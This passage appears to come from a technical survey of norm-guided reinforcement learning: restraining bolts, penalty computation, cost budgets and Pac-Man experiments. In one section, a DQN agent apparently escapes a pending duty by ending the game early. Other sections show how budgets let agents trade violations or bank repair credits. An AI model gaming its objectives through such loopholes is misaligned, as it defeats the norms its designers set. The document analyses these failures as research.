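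Neufeld and colleagues prove a correctness theorem for the method. The formula is true of a run exactly when the run violates no norm, provided that the norms use only the environment's labels and terms that constitutive rules define from them. If a run violates a norm at some step, the prover finds an unfulfilled obligation for that step's set of labels, so the algorithm has marked the set as bad and the formula is false. Conversely, if the formula is false, some step has a bad set of labels, and the run violates a norm at that step.

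The second direction does not hold for the formula as printed, because it lists only the labels that are present in a bad set and ignores those that are absent. For the obligation to stop at a red light, the bad set is $\{\mathit{red\_light}\}$, without `stop`. The printed formula becomes $\Box\neg\mathit{red\_light}$, which is also false of a driver who stops. It can remove exceptions in the same way. If felling a tree is bad without a licence, the formula forbids felling with a licence too. The repair is to include the absent labels in negated form:

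$$\Box\neg(\mathit{red\_light} \land \neg\mathit{stop}).$$

With this change, the theorem and its proof are correct.

The search becomes slow as the number of labels grows. Twenty labels require 1,048,576 calls to the prover, which would take about 19 minutes at the Pac-Man average of 1.1 milliseconds per call. Thirty labels would take almost two weeks. A normative filter repeats the calculation for each action, so five actions take five times as long. Leaving out labels that no rule mentions, or combinations that cannot occur in the environment, shortens the search.

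Both methods check one set of labels at a time, so they cannot represent a duty that remains pending until a deadline. Neufeld lists such temporal obligations as future work. A designer can add labels that record the relevant history, but then needs an automaton or some other memory to maintain them.

### The formula and the supervisor compared

In 2022, the researchers also compared the compiled formulas with the supervisor in the Travelling Merchant. As described earlier, neither the full-compliance formula nor the weak-compliance formula made the pacifist merchant behave as intended. According to Neufeld, the supervisor easily produced the correct behaviour: unloading in the unavoidable area and going around the other.

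The supervisor succeeded because it compares the actions available at each step, whereas a formula only separates compliant runs from all others. Even when every action is a violation, the lesser-evil score ranks unloading above fighting. But the map also helped, because the supervisor considers only the next step and the detour around the second area led to no further danger. On the map with four dangerous areas, the supervisor would block the merchant from entering the second area and so send it through two others.

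A designer could keep this ranking in compiled form by listing the bad label sets for each obligation separately. Each list would become its own violation specification with its own penalty, as in a normative restraining bolt. The prover would resolve exceptions and ranked conflicts before training.

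## Conflicting norms and the choice of penalties

Two norms conflict when the agent cannot obey one without violating the other. A theorem prover can settle a conflict between two rules if the designer has ranked them, but some conflicts come from the environment instead of the rules. "Stay out of dangerous areas" and "reach the market before sunset" are logically compatible, but they conflict on the Merchant map because every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. An agent that learns from penalties always resolves such a conflict, because it picks the policy with the best total return. The designer therefore has to choose penalties that lead the agent to violate the less important norm.

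### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, took an early step towards solving this problem. They write each norm as a compliance formula with a weight. Earlier planning methods looked for the policy most likely to satisfy all the formulas at once. If the norms conflict, that probability is zero under every policy, so these methods cannot tell a good policy from a bad one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore allow the agent to suspend norms temporarily:

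1. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it.
2. If the agent keeps the norm, the norm's automaton processes the new label as usual.
3. If the agent suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight.
4. A planning algorithm looks for the policy that satisfies the formulas on the remaining steps at the lowest expected discounted cost.

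Neufeld and colleagues later adapted the third step for their reset of maintenance obligations.

The test case was a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shared two rooms with a human. It had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt a human who is talking (5), do not get damaged (200), and do not let a human be injured (40,000). The table shows three of the situations, with a discount factor of 0.99.

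| Situation | Option | Violation cost | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot dries up in three steps | Wait | 2.97 | yes |
| | Vacuum it | 200 | no |
| Broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the human | Leave it, even for one step | at least 5,001 | no |
| | Vacuum it | 200 | yes |
| Broken glass, and the human may be on the phone | Warn the human and leave the glass | 103.96 | yes |
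| | Vacuum it | 200 | no |

In the last situation, the robot leaves the floor dirty forever, but discounting limits the cost to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With a discount factor of 0.995, the limit would be 200, the total would rise to about 204, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass and accept the damage. The discount factor therefore determines which norm the robot violates. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They also see problems with the alternatives, because a fixed time horizon similarly neglects the distant future and a long-run average ignores every temporary violation.

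The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of norms. Each norm doubles the number of choices at every step, so four norms multiply the robot's actions by 16, and the automata enlarge the state space as well. The planner has to know the transition probabilities, and the designer has to supply the weights, which Kasenberg and Scheutz chose by hand.

### From a ranking to penalties

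A designer may know which norm matters more without knowing how large the penalty for each violation should be. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, in which the designer ranks the violation specifications and an algorithm computes the penalties.

They treat each norm as a separate objective. Let $N_i^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted number of violations of norm $i$ if the agent starts in state $s$ of the product MDP and follows policy $\pi$. A policy $\pi^*$ is maximally compliant if it is best for every norm at once, from every state:

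$$N_i^{\pi^*}(s) = \min_\pi N_i^\pi(s) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } s.$$

A policy can meet this definition and still violate norms. The pacifist merchant has to enter one dangerous area, but it minimises violations of both its norms by unloading there and avoiding the second area. A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, because the agent can then choose such an action each time.

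This condition fails when norms conflict. At home, the agent can best avoid danger by staying away from the road, but can best reach the market by taking it. The method therefore applies the norms in order of rank. It keeps the policies with the fewest discounted violations of the highest-ranked norm, then, among these, those with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues call the result a prioritized compliance policy.

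Unlike a maximally compliant policy, a prioritized one always exists. Keeping only the policies that are best for the first norm amounts to removing some actions in each state while leaving at least one. The result is a smaller MDP, which has a best policy for the second norm, and the same argument applies to each remaining norm.

### The convex hull and the linear program

To compute penalties that produce this policy, the algorithm must first find the policies that could compete with it. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) extends value iteration to find them. Ordinary value iteration estimates the value of each state by repeatedly adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The extended version, convex hull value iteration, uses vectors with one entry per objective. At each state it keeps every vector that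 would be best under some choice of weights and discards the rest. The remaining policies form the convex hull.

The algorithm then picks out the prioritized policy $\pi^*$ and solves a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities. With $V_R^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from the task and $p_i$ for the penalty on norm $i$, the program is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_R^{\pi^*}(s) - \sum_i p_i N_i^{\pi^*}(s) \;\ge\; V_R^{\pi}(s) - \sum_i p_i N_i^{\pi}(s) + \varepsilon$$

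for every competing policy $\pi$ and every state $s$, with all penalties positive. The small number $\varepsilon$ ensures that $\pi^*$ wins outright instead of tying. Read literally, the inequality can never hold in a state from which $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ behave identically, so it has to cover only policies whose values differ there.

The main theorem guarantees that every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritized compliance policy. It does not cover an agent that has trained too briefly to find an optimal policy. To save work, the researchers also imposed the inequalities only at the merchant's starting position, so the penalties may not be sufficient in states that the merchant would reach only by leaving the intended route.

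Neufeld and colleagues adapted this combination of convex hulls and linear programming from research on moral values, where designers wrote the ethical rewards by hand. That research has continued separately. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related algorithm to an autonomous vehicle that has to balance safety, comfort and its own objective. The vehicle learns different behaviour when the designer reorders the values.

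### The market before sunset

In the test of conflicting norms, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant went through the first dangerous area, which was unavoidable, and took the detour around the second.

The algorithm computed a penalty of 15.5 for missing the sunset and 57.5 for being in danger. The sunset norm ranks higher, but its penalty is only about a quarter as large. A simplified map, without discounting, shows how this can happen. The merchant can stay at home, take a detour through one dangerous area or go directly through two. Each dangerous area entered counts as one violation. The last three columns give each policy's total under different penalties, with the sunset penalty listed first and the best policy in bold.

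| Policy | Task reward | Misses sunset? | Areas entered | (25, 62) | (25, 100) | (1, 52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | yes | 0 | −25 | **−25** | **−1** |
| Detour | 40 | no | 1 | **−22** | −60 | −12 |
| Direct route | 100 | no | 2 | −24 | −100 | −4 |

If the sunset norm ranks first, the merchant should take the detour. The direct route earns 60 points more, so the penalty for danger, $p_D$, has to exceed 60. Staying at home must also be worse than the detour. The merchant already gains 40 points by going to market, so the sunset penalty has to make up only the difference:

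$$p_S > p_D - 40.$$

The smallest suitable penalties are just over 20 for missing the sunset and just over 60 for danger. The sunset norm can have a smaller penalty because the task already rewards the merchant for obeying it, whereas the ban on danger conflicts with the task.

A designer cannot raise the penalties for conflicting norms one at a time. Someone who thinks of penalties as measures of importance might raise the penalty for danger to 100 as a precaution, and the merchant would then stay at home and violate the highest-ranked norm.

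The ranking also can't be inferred from the penalties, because the ban on danger has the larger penalty under both rankings. If the designer ranks the ban on danger first, the merchant should stay at home, and the smallest suitable penalties are just over 50 for danger and almost nothing for missing the sunset.

The same norm can also need very different penalties in different settings. Enforcing the ban on danger took a penalty of only 2.9 in the pacifist case, where the duty to unload already made the second area unattractive, but 57.5 in the sunset case, where the merchant could fight and keep its goods. The penalty needed therefore depends on the map, the task and the other norms together, so a designer who adds a norm may have to recalculate all the other penalties.

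### What the computation costs

The computation for the sunset case, which has two norms on a small grid, took about 2.5 hours on one server core and up to 256 GB of memory. The other 2025 cases ran on a machine with 16 GB. The designer runs the computation only once, before training, but the time and memory it needs grow steeply. In the worst case, the convex hull contains a separate point for every deterministic policy. An environment with five actions and 20 states has $5^{20}$ such policies, or about 95 trillion. The norm automata add more states, though the program can skip states the agent can never reach.

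Like ordinary value iteration, the procedure averages over possible next states, so it uses their probabilities. The merchant learns without a model of its environment, but calculating its penalties relies on one.

### The car that never leaves the garage

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues objected to their own strict ranking of norms. Suppose a self-driving car's highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Because every journey involves some risk of a collision and staying in the garage involves none, the car never leaves under a strict ranking, however small the risk and however important the journey. The Pac-Man agent that never moved from its starting position under lexicographic order had the same problem.

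One remedy is to add a threshold to each objective. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes this as thresholded lexicographic selection. If the car's estimate for collisions meets the threshold, the car ignores further improvements and moves on to the next objective. The designer then has to decide how much risk is acceptable for each norm.

Neufeld and colleagues instead let the designer define a scoring function and look for the policy with the highest score, which they call an approximately ideal policy. In principle, the function can measure anything about the agent's behaviour. The one they use combines the task return $G$ with the number of violations $v_i$ of each norm:

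$$\zeta(\pi) = \frac{E_\pi[G]}{r_{\max}} + \sum_i b^{\rho_i}\, E_\pi\!\left[1 - \frac{v_i}{M_i}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $M_i$ is the largest possible number of violations of norm $i$ in an episode, and $\rho_i$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. The base $b$ determines how strictly the ranking applies. A result by Sherali and Soyster implies that the function reproduces a strict ranking once $b$ is large enough, while a value close to 1 gives all the norms and the task similar weight.

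Suppose the collision norm has rank 1, and driving earns the car 90% of the maximum reward with a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision per journey. Driving scores $0.9 + 0.999b$ and staying in the garage scores $b$. The car should drive as long as $b$ is below 900, and Neufeld and colleagues used $b = 10$.

### Searching for penalties

Computing a convex hull for Pac-Man would be infeasible, so the researchers searched for penalties by sampling. For each set of norms, a program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trained five agents on each combination, had each agent play 1,000 games, and computed the average score $\zeta$. It then used the results to choose promising combinations for later trials.

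Strictly speaking, the scoring function already contains a set of penalties. Multiplying it by $r_{\max}$ and dropping the constant terms gives

$$E_\pi[G] - \sum_i \frac{r_{\max}\, b^{\rho_i}}{M_i}\, E_\pi[v_i],$$

which is reward minus a fixed amount per violation. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that always found the optimal policy could train on these amounts directly. In the Pac-Man study, the maximum score was 1,795 and Pac-Man could eat at most four ghosts per game, so a ban on eating ghosts with rank 1 would have a penalty of about 4,490 per ghost. The search settled on 1,637, since compliance had stopped improving noticeably well before the higher figure. For a norm with rank 2 that the agent can violate once per game, the formula gives 179,500, far outside the range of the search.

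The designer decides how much one norm is worth against another by choosing $b$, the ranks and the scale $M_i$, so the search is needed only to find penalties from which a particular, imperfect learning algorithm learns good behaviour. It gives no guarantee like that of the 2025 theorem. As a check, the researchers also ran the search on the Travelling Merchant. It found different penalties from the linear program, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy.

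Searching also takes a lot of computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. For a set of norms that needs this much training, 100 trials with five agents each would take 2,500 core-hours, though many of the runs can be done in parallel.

### Deep learning and the Pac-Man norms

The 2026 study replaced the table of estimated returns with neural networks, which can handle far more states, and used two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return of each action, as Q-learning does. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how much they change in each update. Both received the current state of every norm automaton as extra input.

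The maze measured 5 by 18 cells and contained 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. The researchers combined four norms:

- **vegan** forbids eating ghosts of either colour.
- **permBlue** permits eating blue ghosts, as an exception to **vegan**.
- **hungry** requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **penalty** requires Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost.

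In HungryVegan, **hungry** conflicts directly with **vegan** and has priority over it. The best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost. HungryVegetarian adds the permission, which removes the conflict in principle, because eating a blue ghost then satisfies **hungry** without breaking any norm. HungryPenaltyVegan consists of HungryVegan plus the contrary-to-duty obligation.

After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents for each setting and let each play 10,000 games. This avoided overstating performance, since the best result among many trials is partly luck. The agents in the table received 83 numerical features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts. "Forbidden ghosts" includes only ghosts that the norms in question ban, or all ghosts when there are no norms.

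| Norms | Algorithm | Games with **hungry** violated | Forbidden ghosts per game | Permitted blue ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.712 | | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| | PPO | 72.7% | 3.644 | | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | | 0.009 | | 93.1% | 869 |
| | PPO | | 0.005 | | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | | 0.053 | 1.90 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| | PPO | | 0.024 | 0.73 | 87.7% | 963 |
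| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | | | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| | PPO | 5.6% | | | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | | 18.1% | 44 |
| | PPO | 3.6% | 1.032 | | 81.7% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.206 | 1.86 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| | PPO | 4.8% | 0.400 | 1.79 | 86.4% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | | 77.4% | 856 |
| | PPO | 3.3% | 1.099 | | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Both algorithms learned the simple ban almost perfectly. The number of ghosts eaten fell by more than 99.7%, and Pac-Man won more often than without norms.

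The two algorithms differed more clearly in how they used the permission. DQN ate 1.90 of a possible two blue ghosts per game. PPO ate only 0.73, about 60% fewer than without norms, and lost points as a result. Leaving permitted ghosts alone violated no norm, but PPO had learned a stricter ban than the designer wrote. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the chosen features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. Features that ignored colour had caused a similar problem in the 2022 experiments.

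### Where the conflict went wrong

Under HungryVegan, PPO came close to the intended compromise. It satisfied **hungry** in more than 96% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost after it had already violated **hungry**, so it gained nothing.

DQN failed, violating the higher-ranked norm, **hungry**, in 40.6% of games and winning only 18.1%. It ate an average of 0.093 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most 9.3% of games. In at least half of all games, therefore, it neither violated **hungry** nor ate a ghost, which is possible only if the game ended before the score reached 100.

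From these figures, DQN appears to have learned to escape the pending duty by ending the game early, the loophole described earlier. Losing a game subtracts 500 points, while the penalties in the search went up to 5,000, so an early loss can carry a smaller penalty than breaking either norm. A designer could test this explanation by also penalising a duty that is still pending when the game ends.

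The penalties may also have contributed. The researchers searched for them with PPO, which did better on this set of norms in preliminary runs, and then reused them for DQN. Under HungryPenaltyVegan, which includes the same two norms but has its own penalties, DQN ate a ghost in most games and violated **hungry** in only 11.9%, so DQN can learn something close to the compromise.

The contrary-to-duty obligation itself was easy to enforce, because an agent that gives up a turn loses only one point and is briefly delayed. DQN always gave up its turn after eating a ghost, and PPO failed to do so 0.0032 times per game, or about once in every 340 ghosts eaten.

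### How strict should the ranking be?

Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of the base $b$ by recalculating which of the penalties they had sampled for HungryVegetarian scored best under other values of $b$. This required no new training, because $b$ appears only in the scoring function. Larger values of $b$ led to slightly fewer violations of **hungry** but considerably more forbidden ghosts eaten. The average game score rose because Pac-Man earns 200 points for each of those ghosts.

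Two of the trained settings show the trade-off. With the original penalties, PPO violated **hungry** in 4.8% of games and ate 0.400 forbidden ghosts per game. With a second set of penalties, DQN violated **hungry** in 7.8% of games and ate 0.052 forbidden ghosts per game. Pac-Man can eat at most two orange ghosts per game, so with ranks of 2 and 1, PPO scores better if $b$ is above about 6 and DQN scores better if it is below. Many people would prefer DQN, which commits far fewer violations overall, but PPO scores better at the chosen value of 10.

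Choosing $b$ is thus a moral judgement expressed as a number. Under HungryVegan with $b = 10$, one violation of **hungry** lowers the score by 100 and eating one forbidden ghost lowers it by $10/4 = 2.5$, so one missed deadline counts as much as eating 40 ghosts. The ratio also depends on the maze. If more power pellets allowed Pac-Man to eat eight ghosts per game, each ghost would count half as much, even though the ranking stayed the same.

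### Learning from images

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on pictures of the game. The program converted each picture to greyscale, shrank it and combined two successive frames to show movement. The norm automata still received correct labels, so the agent had to learn how to act but not how to recognise violations.

| Norms | Games with **hungry** violated | Forbidden ghosts per game | Permitted blue ghosts per game | Games won |
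|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 3.651 | | 83.8% |
| Vegan | | 0.001 | | 88.1% |
| Vegetarian | | 0.101 | 1.58 | 89.8% |
| Hungry, average | 13.9% | | | 65.2% |
| Hungry, best trial | 7.4% | | | 85.8% |

For the simple ban, pictures worked even better than features. But vegetarian agents that used pictures made about twice as many mistakes as those that used features, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. The pictures were also greyscale, which probably made the colours even harder to distinguish.

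Training failed for all the sets that combine **hungry** with **vegan**, including the one with the permission. The researchers attribute this to the delay in the penalty for **hungry**, which Pac-Man incurs when its score reaches 100, long after it passed up the chance to eat a ghost. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate. An agent that explores by trial and error therefore learns quickly that eating ghosts is penalised, but has little evidence that avoiding them is penalised too. Extra rewards for progress towards fulfilling a duty might help, but existing techniques would need adapting to norms.

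### Comparison with other methods

Two other methods, *policy fixes* and *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, had results for comparable norms in Pac-Man. Both use a logic-based planner to correct the agent's decisions. The table compares violations per game, with average scores in brackets.

| Method | Vegan | Vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt with PPO | 0.005 (839) | 0.024 (963) |
| Restraining bolt with DQN | 0.009 (869) | 0.053 (1,214) |
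| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 (825) | 0.03 (1,139) |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 (793) | 0.05 (900) |

For the vegan norm, the restraining bolts had far fewer violations and higher scores. For the vegetarian norm, PPO had slightly fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL but a lower score, while DQN had a higher score but more violations.

Differences between the methods limit the comparison. The agents with restraining bolts trained on more games, though each training step was faster because no planner had to run. The planners need an abstract model of the game. They also cover only maintenance obligations, so the comparison leaves out **hungry**, and no other method in the table was tested on the conflict that DQN failed to resolve.

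The largest set in the study has three norms and one conflict. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger sets to need only modestly more trials, and they name autonomous driving as a future test.

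## What a scalar cost budget can and cannot represent

A designer who uses penalties has to weigh each violation against the task rewards. With a cost budget, the designer only has to decide how much violation is acceptable. If the designer later multiplies every task reward by ten, a penalised agent may start breaking norms it used to follow, whereas a budget still allows the same policies.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues reviewed methods related to their own, covering shields that block unsafe actions, planners that maximise the chance of satisfying a formula, and multi-objective learning. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues added learning from demonstrations and logic-based planning. Neither review mentions a method that puts norms under a cost budget, so the effect of a budget on repair duties and unavoidable violations has to be worked out from the budget's definition. There are published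 theorems on the related question of what goals a single reward can express.

### Trading one violation for another

Suppose breaking a primary norm costs 1, and failing to repair the violation costs another 5. A repaired violation then costs 1 and an unrepaired one costs 6. The table compares a single budget of 10 with two separate budgets, 10 for violations and 0 for missing repairs. Costs are not discounted.

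| Repaired violations | Unrepaired violations | Total cost | Single budget of 10 | Separate budgets of 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | allowed | ruled out |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | allowed | ruled out |
| 0 | 2 | 12 | ruled out | ruled out |

Under the single budget, ten repaired violations count the same as one unrepaired and four repaired violations, so the agent chooses whichever option earns more task reward. If each violation gains 8 points and each repair loses 3, the first option earns 50 points and the second earns 28. The agent therefore violates the primary norm ten times and repairs every violation. If each repair loses 7 points instead, the options earn 10 and 12 points, so the agent leaves one violation unrepaired. In both cases the agent uses the whole budget, because every violation brings it some gain.

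A larger cost for missing repairs makes each one use more of the budget, but the agent can still trade them against other costs. The budget limits only the average cost per run, so even if an unrepaired violation cost 100, the agent could leave one unrepaired in every tenth run.

Separate budgets prevent this trade. With a budget of zero for missing repairs, the agent has to repair every violation it commits. However, violations of the same norm remain interchangeable. A budget of ten late returns allows a borrower to return ten books late to the same lender. To protect each lender, the designer needs a separate cost and budget for each.

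A designer might accept an occasional missed repair and require the agent to repair nine violations out of ten. The constraint is

$$E[\text{unrepaired violations}] - 0.1\,E[\text{all violations}] \le 0.$$

A repaired violation now contributes −0.1 to the total, a credit like an excess refund. An agent can use these credits to leave one serious violation unrepaired, by committing nine trivial ones and repairing them.

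Discounting lets the agent substitute later violations for earlier ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 1, the agent may break the norm once at the first step. It may also comply for 22 steps and then break the norm at every step forever, because

$$\sum_{t=22}^{\infty} 0.9^t = \frac{0.9^{22}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.985.$$

A budget can also make it optimal to comply at random. Suppose a detour earns 40 points with no violations, a direct road earns 100 points with two violations, and the budget is 1. An agent that tosses a coin before each journey averages 70 points and one violation, so it stays within the budget and earns more than an agent that always takes the detour. Under a penalty $p$ per violation, the direct road is worth $100 - 2p$, so the agent strictly prefers one route unless $p$ is exactly 30.

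### Violations that could not be avoided

People usually excuse someone who had no choice but to break a norm and then made amends, but they are less forgiving if the person could have complied. A cost budget cannot distinguish these cases from the agent's conduct alone.

Suppose the pacifist merchant's only road to the market passes through a dangerous area on one map, while a second map adds a safe detour that branches off before the area. On either map, the merchant can enter the area, unload its goods when attacked and walk on to the market. If the two journeys produce the same sequence of labels, every norm automaton goes through the same states and produces the same costs. Any threshold on the total cost then allows both journeys or rules out both, whatever weights the designer has chosen.

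A penalty can produce the right behaviour on both maps, because the agent compares the available policies. Suppose the merchant has to travel, the dangerous road earns 60 points with one violation, and the detour earns 50 with none. The merchant unloads whenever bandits attack.

| Rule | Map without a detour | Map with a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0 | No policy satisfies it | Takes the detour |
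| Budget of 1 | Takes the dangerous road | Takes the dangerous road |
| Budget equal to the lowest achievable number | Takes the dangerous road | Takes the detour |
| Penalty of 20 | Takes the dangerous road | Takes the detour |

Any penalty above 10 works on both maps, although the figure would change if the gain from the dangerous road did. No fixed budget works on both. The designer has to set the budget to the lowest achievable number of violations,

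$$d^* = \min_\pi J_C(\pi),$$

which is 1 on one map and 0 on the other.

A budget equal to the lowest achievable cost leaves only the policies with the fewest violations, and the agent picks the one with the highest reward among them. This ranks the norm strictly above the task, so a car that faces any risk of collision on the road would stay in its garage. Slater's condition also fails, as it does for a budget of zero, because no policy can have a cost strictly below the budget.

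The designer can estimate $d^*$ by first training an agent only to avoid violations, but the estimate is valid only for the mixture of situations in which that agent trained. Suppose half of all journeys have no detour, so that $d^* = 0.5$. The designer then trains another merchant with this budget in a region where only a fifth of journeys have no detour. Unavoidable violations use up 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 allows the merchant to take the dangerous road on 37.5% of the journeys that have a detour.

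### Charging only for avoidable violations

The program subtracts 20 points when the merchant takes the dangerous road, whether or not the map has another route. This penalty guides the merchant's choice, but someone who reads the list of penalties afterwards can't tell a forced violation from a needless one.

A different cost would separate them. Let $V_N^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted number of future violations from state $s$, and let $Q_N^*(s,a)$ be the lowest number if the agent first takes action $a$. The designer can charge

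$$e(s,a) = Q_N^*(s,a) - V_N^*(s).$$

This is the number of additional violations that the action makes inevitable. It is zero for the best available action, even if that action breaks a norm. Each $Q_N^*$ consists of the immediate violation cost plus the discounted $V_N^*$ of the next state, so when the charges are added up over a run, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J_C(\pi) - d^*.$$

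On either map, a budget of zero on this charge permits unavoidable violations and rules out avoidable ones. The merchant incurs the charge when it turns down the dangerous road at the fork, not when the bandits appear. After that turn, a budget that the designer recalculated from the merchant's current position would excuse the violation as unavoidable, even though the merchant's own choice made it so.

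A small positive budget on the charge allows for risk. If driving adds an expected 0.001 collisions to a journey, a budget of 0.001 permits the journey. A second budget for repairs can stay at zero.

The charge depends on accurate estimates of future violations, which norm-guided agents already try to learn. In the small Pac-Man game, their estimates were so inaccurate that the agents committed many violations they could have avoided. With errors this large, the charge would not reliably measure blame.

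### Prices and sanctions

Even when a penalty produces the right behaviour, it arguably changes the norm's meaning from "you must not enter" to "you may enter for 20 points". Cooter (1984) gave this distinction its standard names in *Prices and Sanctions*: a price is what people pay to do something permitted, while a sanction is what they suffer for doing something forbidden.

Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short summary drawing on Cooter's article, describes two differences in how people respond to sanctions and prices. Most people obey a reasonable legal standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard matters more than the exact size of the sanction. A sanction also makes a person's costs jump where conduct becomes illegal, whereas a price does not. Some people nevertheless treat sanctions as prices and discount them by the chance of getting caught.

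A learning agent trained with penalties breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, because it has no respect for the law that might make it obey anyway. The size of the penalty therefore matters much more for the agent than for most people. If the labels capture only three-quarters of its violations, a penalty of 80 has the same effect on its choices as a certain penalty of 60.

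The cost from a norm automaton jumps at the boundary between compliance and violation. For a driver at the speed limit, driving one kilometre per hour faster raises the cost from 0 to $p$. But if the label only records whether the car is speeding, the cost per step is the same however far the car exceeds the limit, so an agent that breaks the limit has no reason to break it only slightly.

A norm sets the threshold between zero violations and one, but a cost budget moves it to the budget's limit. Under a budget of ten violations, the first ten don't reduce the agent's reward and the eleventh is unacceptable, so the budget works like permission to violate the norm ten times. Only a budget of zero puts the threshold where the norm does, and under that budget repair duties, which apply only after a violation, have no effect.

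### The day-care study

The best-known evidence that a fine can work like a price comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the contract did not specify what would happen if parents arrived late. When they did, a teacher stayed with the children.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four were the control group. For comparison, the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels and the fine for illegal parking was 75. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

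The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published figures for each centre.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

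Late arrivals roughly doubled and did not fall again when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would react to frequent lateness, and it might have excluded their child. The fine led them to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and cancelling it did not restore their earlier uncertainty. The researchers do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

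In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put the same situation to people in an online survey. In their initial results, a fine reduced how late people expected to be, and they did not find the change in moral attitudes that would explain why a fine backfires. This does not refute the original study, which recorded what parents did, because the survey measured only what people thought they would do. But the original result comes from ten centres in one part of one city and a single small fine.

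### Why the result does not carry over to the agent

The reversal in Haifa cannot happen to an agent that always finds the best policy for a fixed reward. Let $R$ and $C$ be the return and the number of violations of its best policy under a penalty $p$, and let $R'$ and $C'$ be the same quantities under a larger penalty $p'$. Each policy is best under its own penalty, so

$$R - pC \ge R' - pC' \quad\text{and}\quad R' - p'C' \ge R - p'C.$$

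Adding the two inequalities gives $(p' - p)(C - C') \ge 0$, so $C'$ is at most $C$. If everything else stays the same, introducing or raising a penalty for breaking a norm never makes the agent break it more often. This result does not apply to the parents, because the fine also changed their beliefs about the centre.

The Pac-Man experiments of 2026 fit this result. When the only norm was a ban on eating ghosts, Neufeld and colleagues found that violations fell as the penalty rose and then levelled off. The guarantee covers only the norm whose penalty rises. When they added a duty to eat a ghost early in the game, setting the penalty for eating ghosts too high led to more violations of that duty.

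### Penalties too large to be worth paying

A defender of penalties can reply that a price nobody would ever pay has the same effect as a prohibition. This is correct for an agent that learns an optimal policy in a finite environment. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in task return between any two policies. Among the deterministic policies that commit more violations than necessary, let $\delta$ be the smallest excess over $d^*$. Avoidable violations can then gain the agent at most $\Delta$, and they lose it at least $p\,\delta$. If

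$$p > \frac{\Delta}{\delta},$$

every optimal policy has the lowest achievable number of violations. Where full compliance is possible, the agent complies fully. For several ranked norms, the linear program described earlier finds penalties with the corresponding guarantee.

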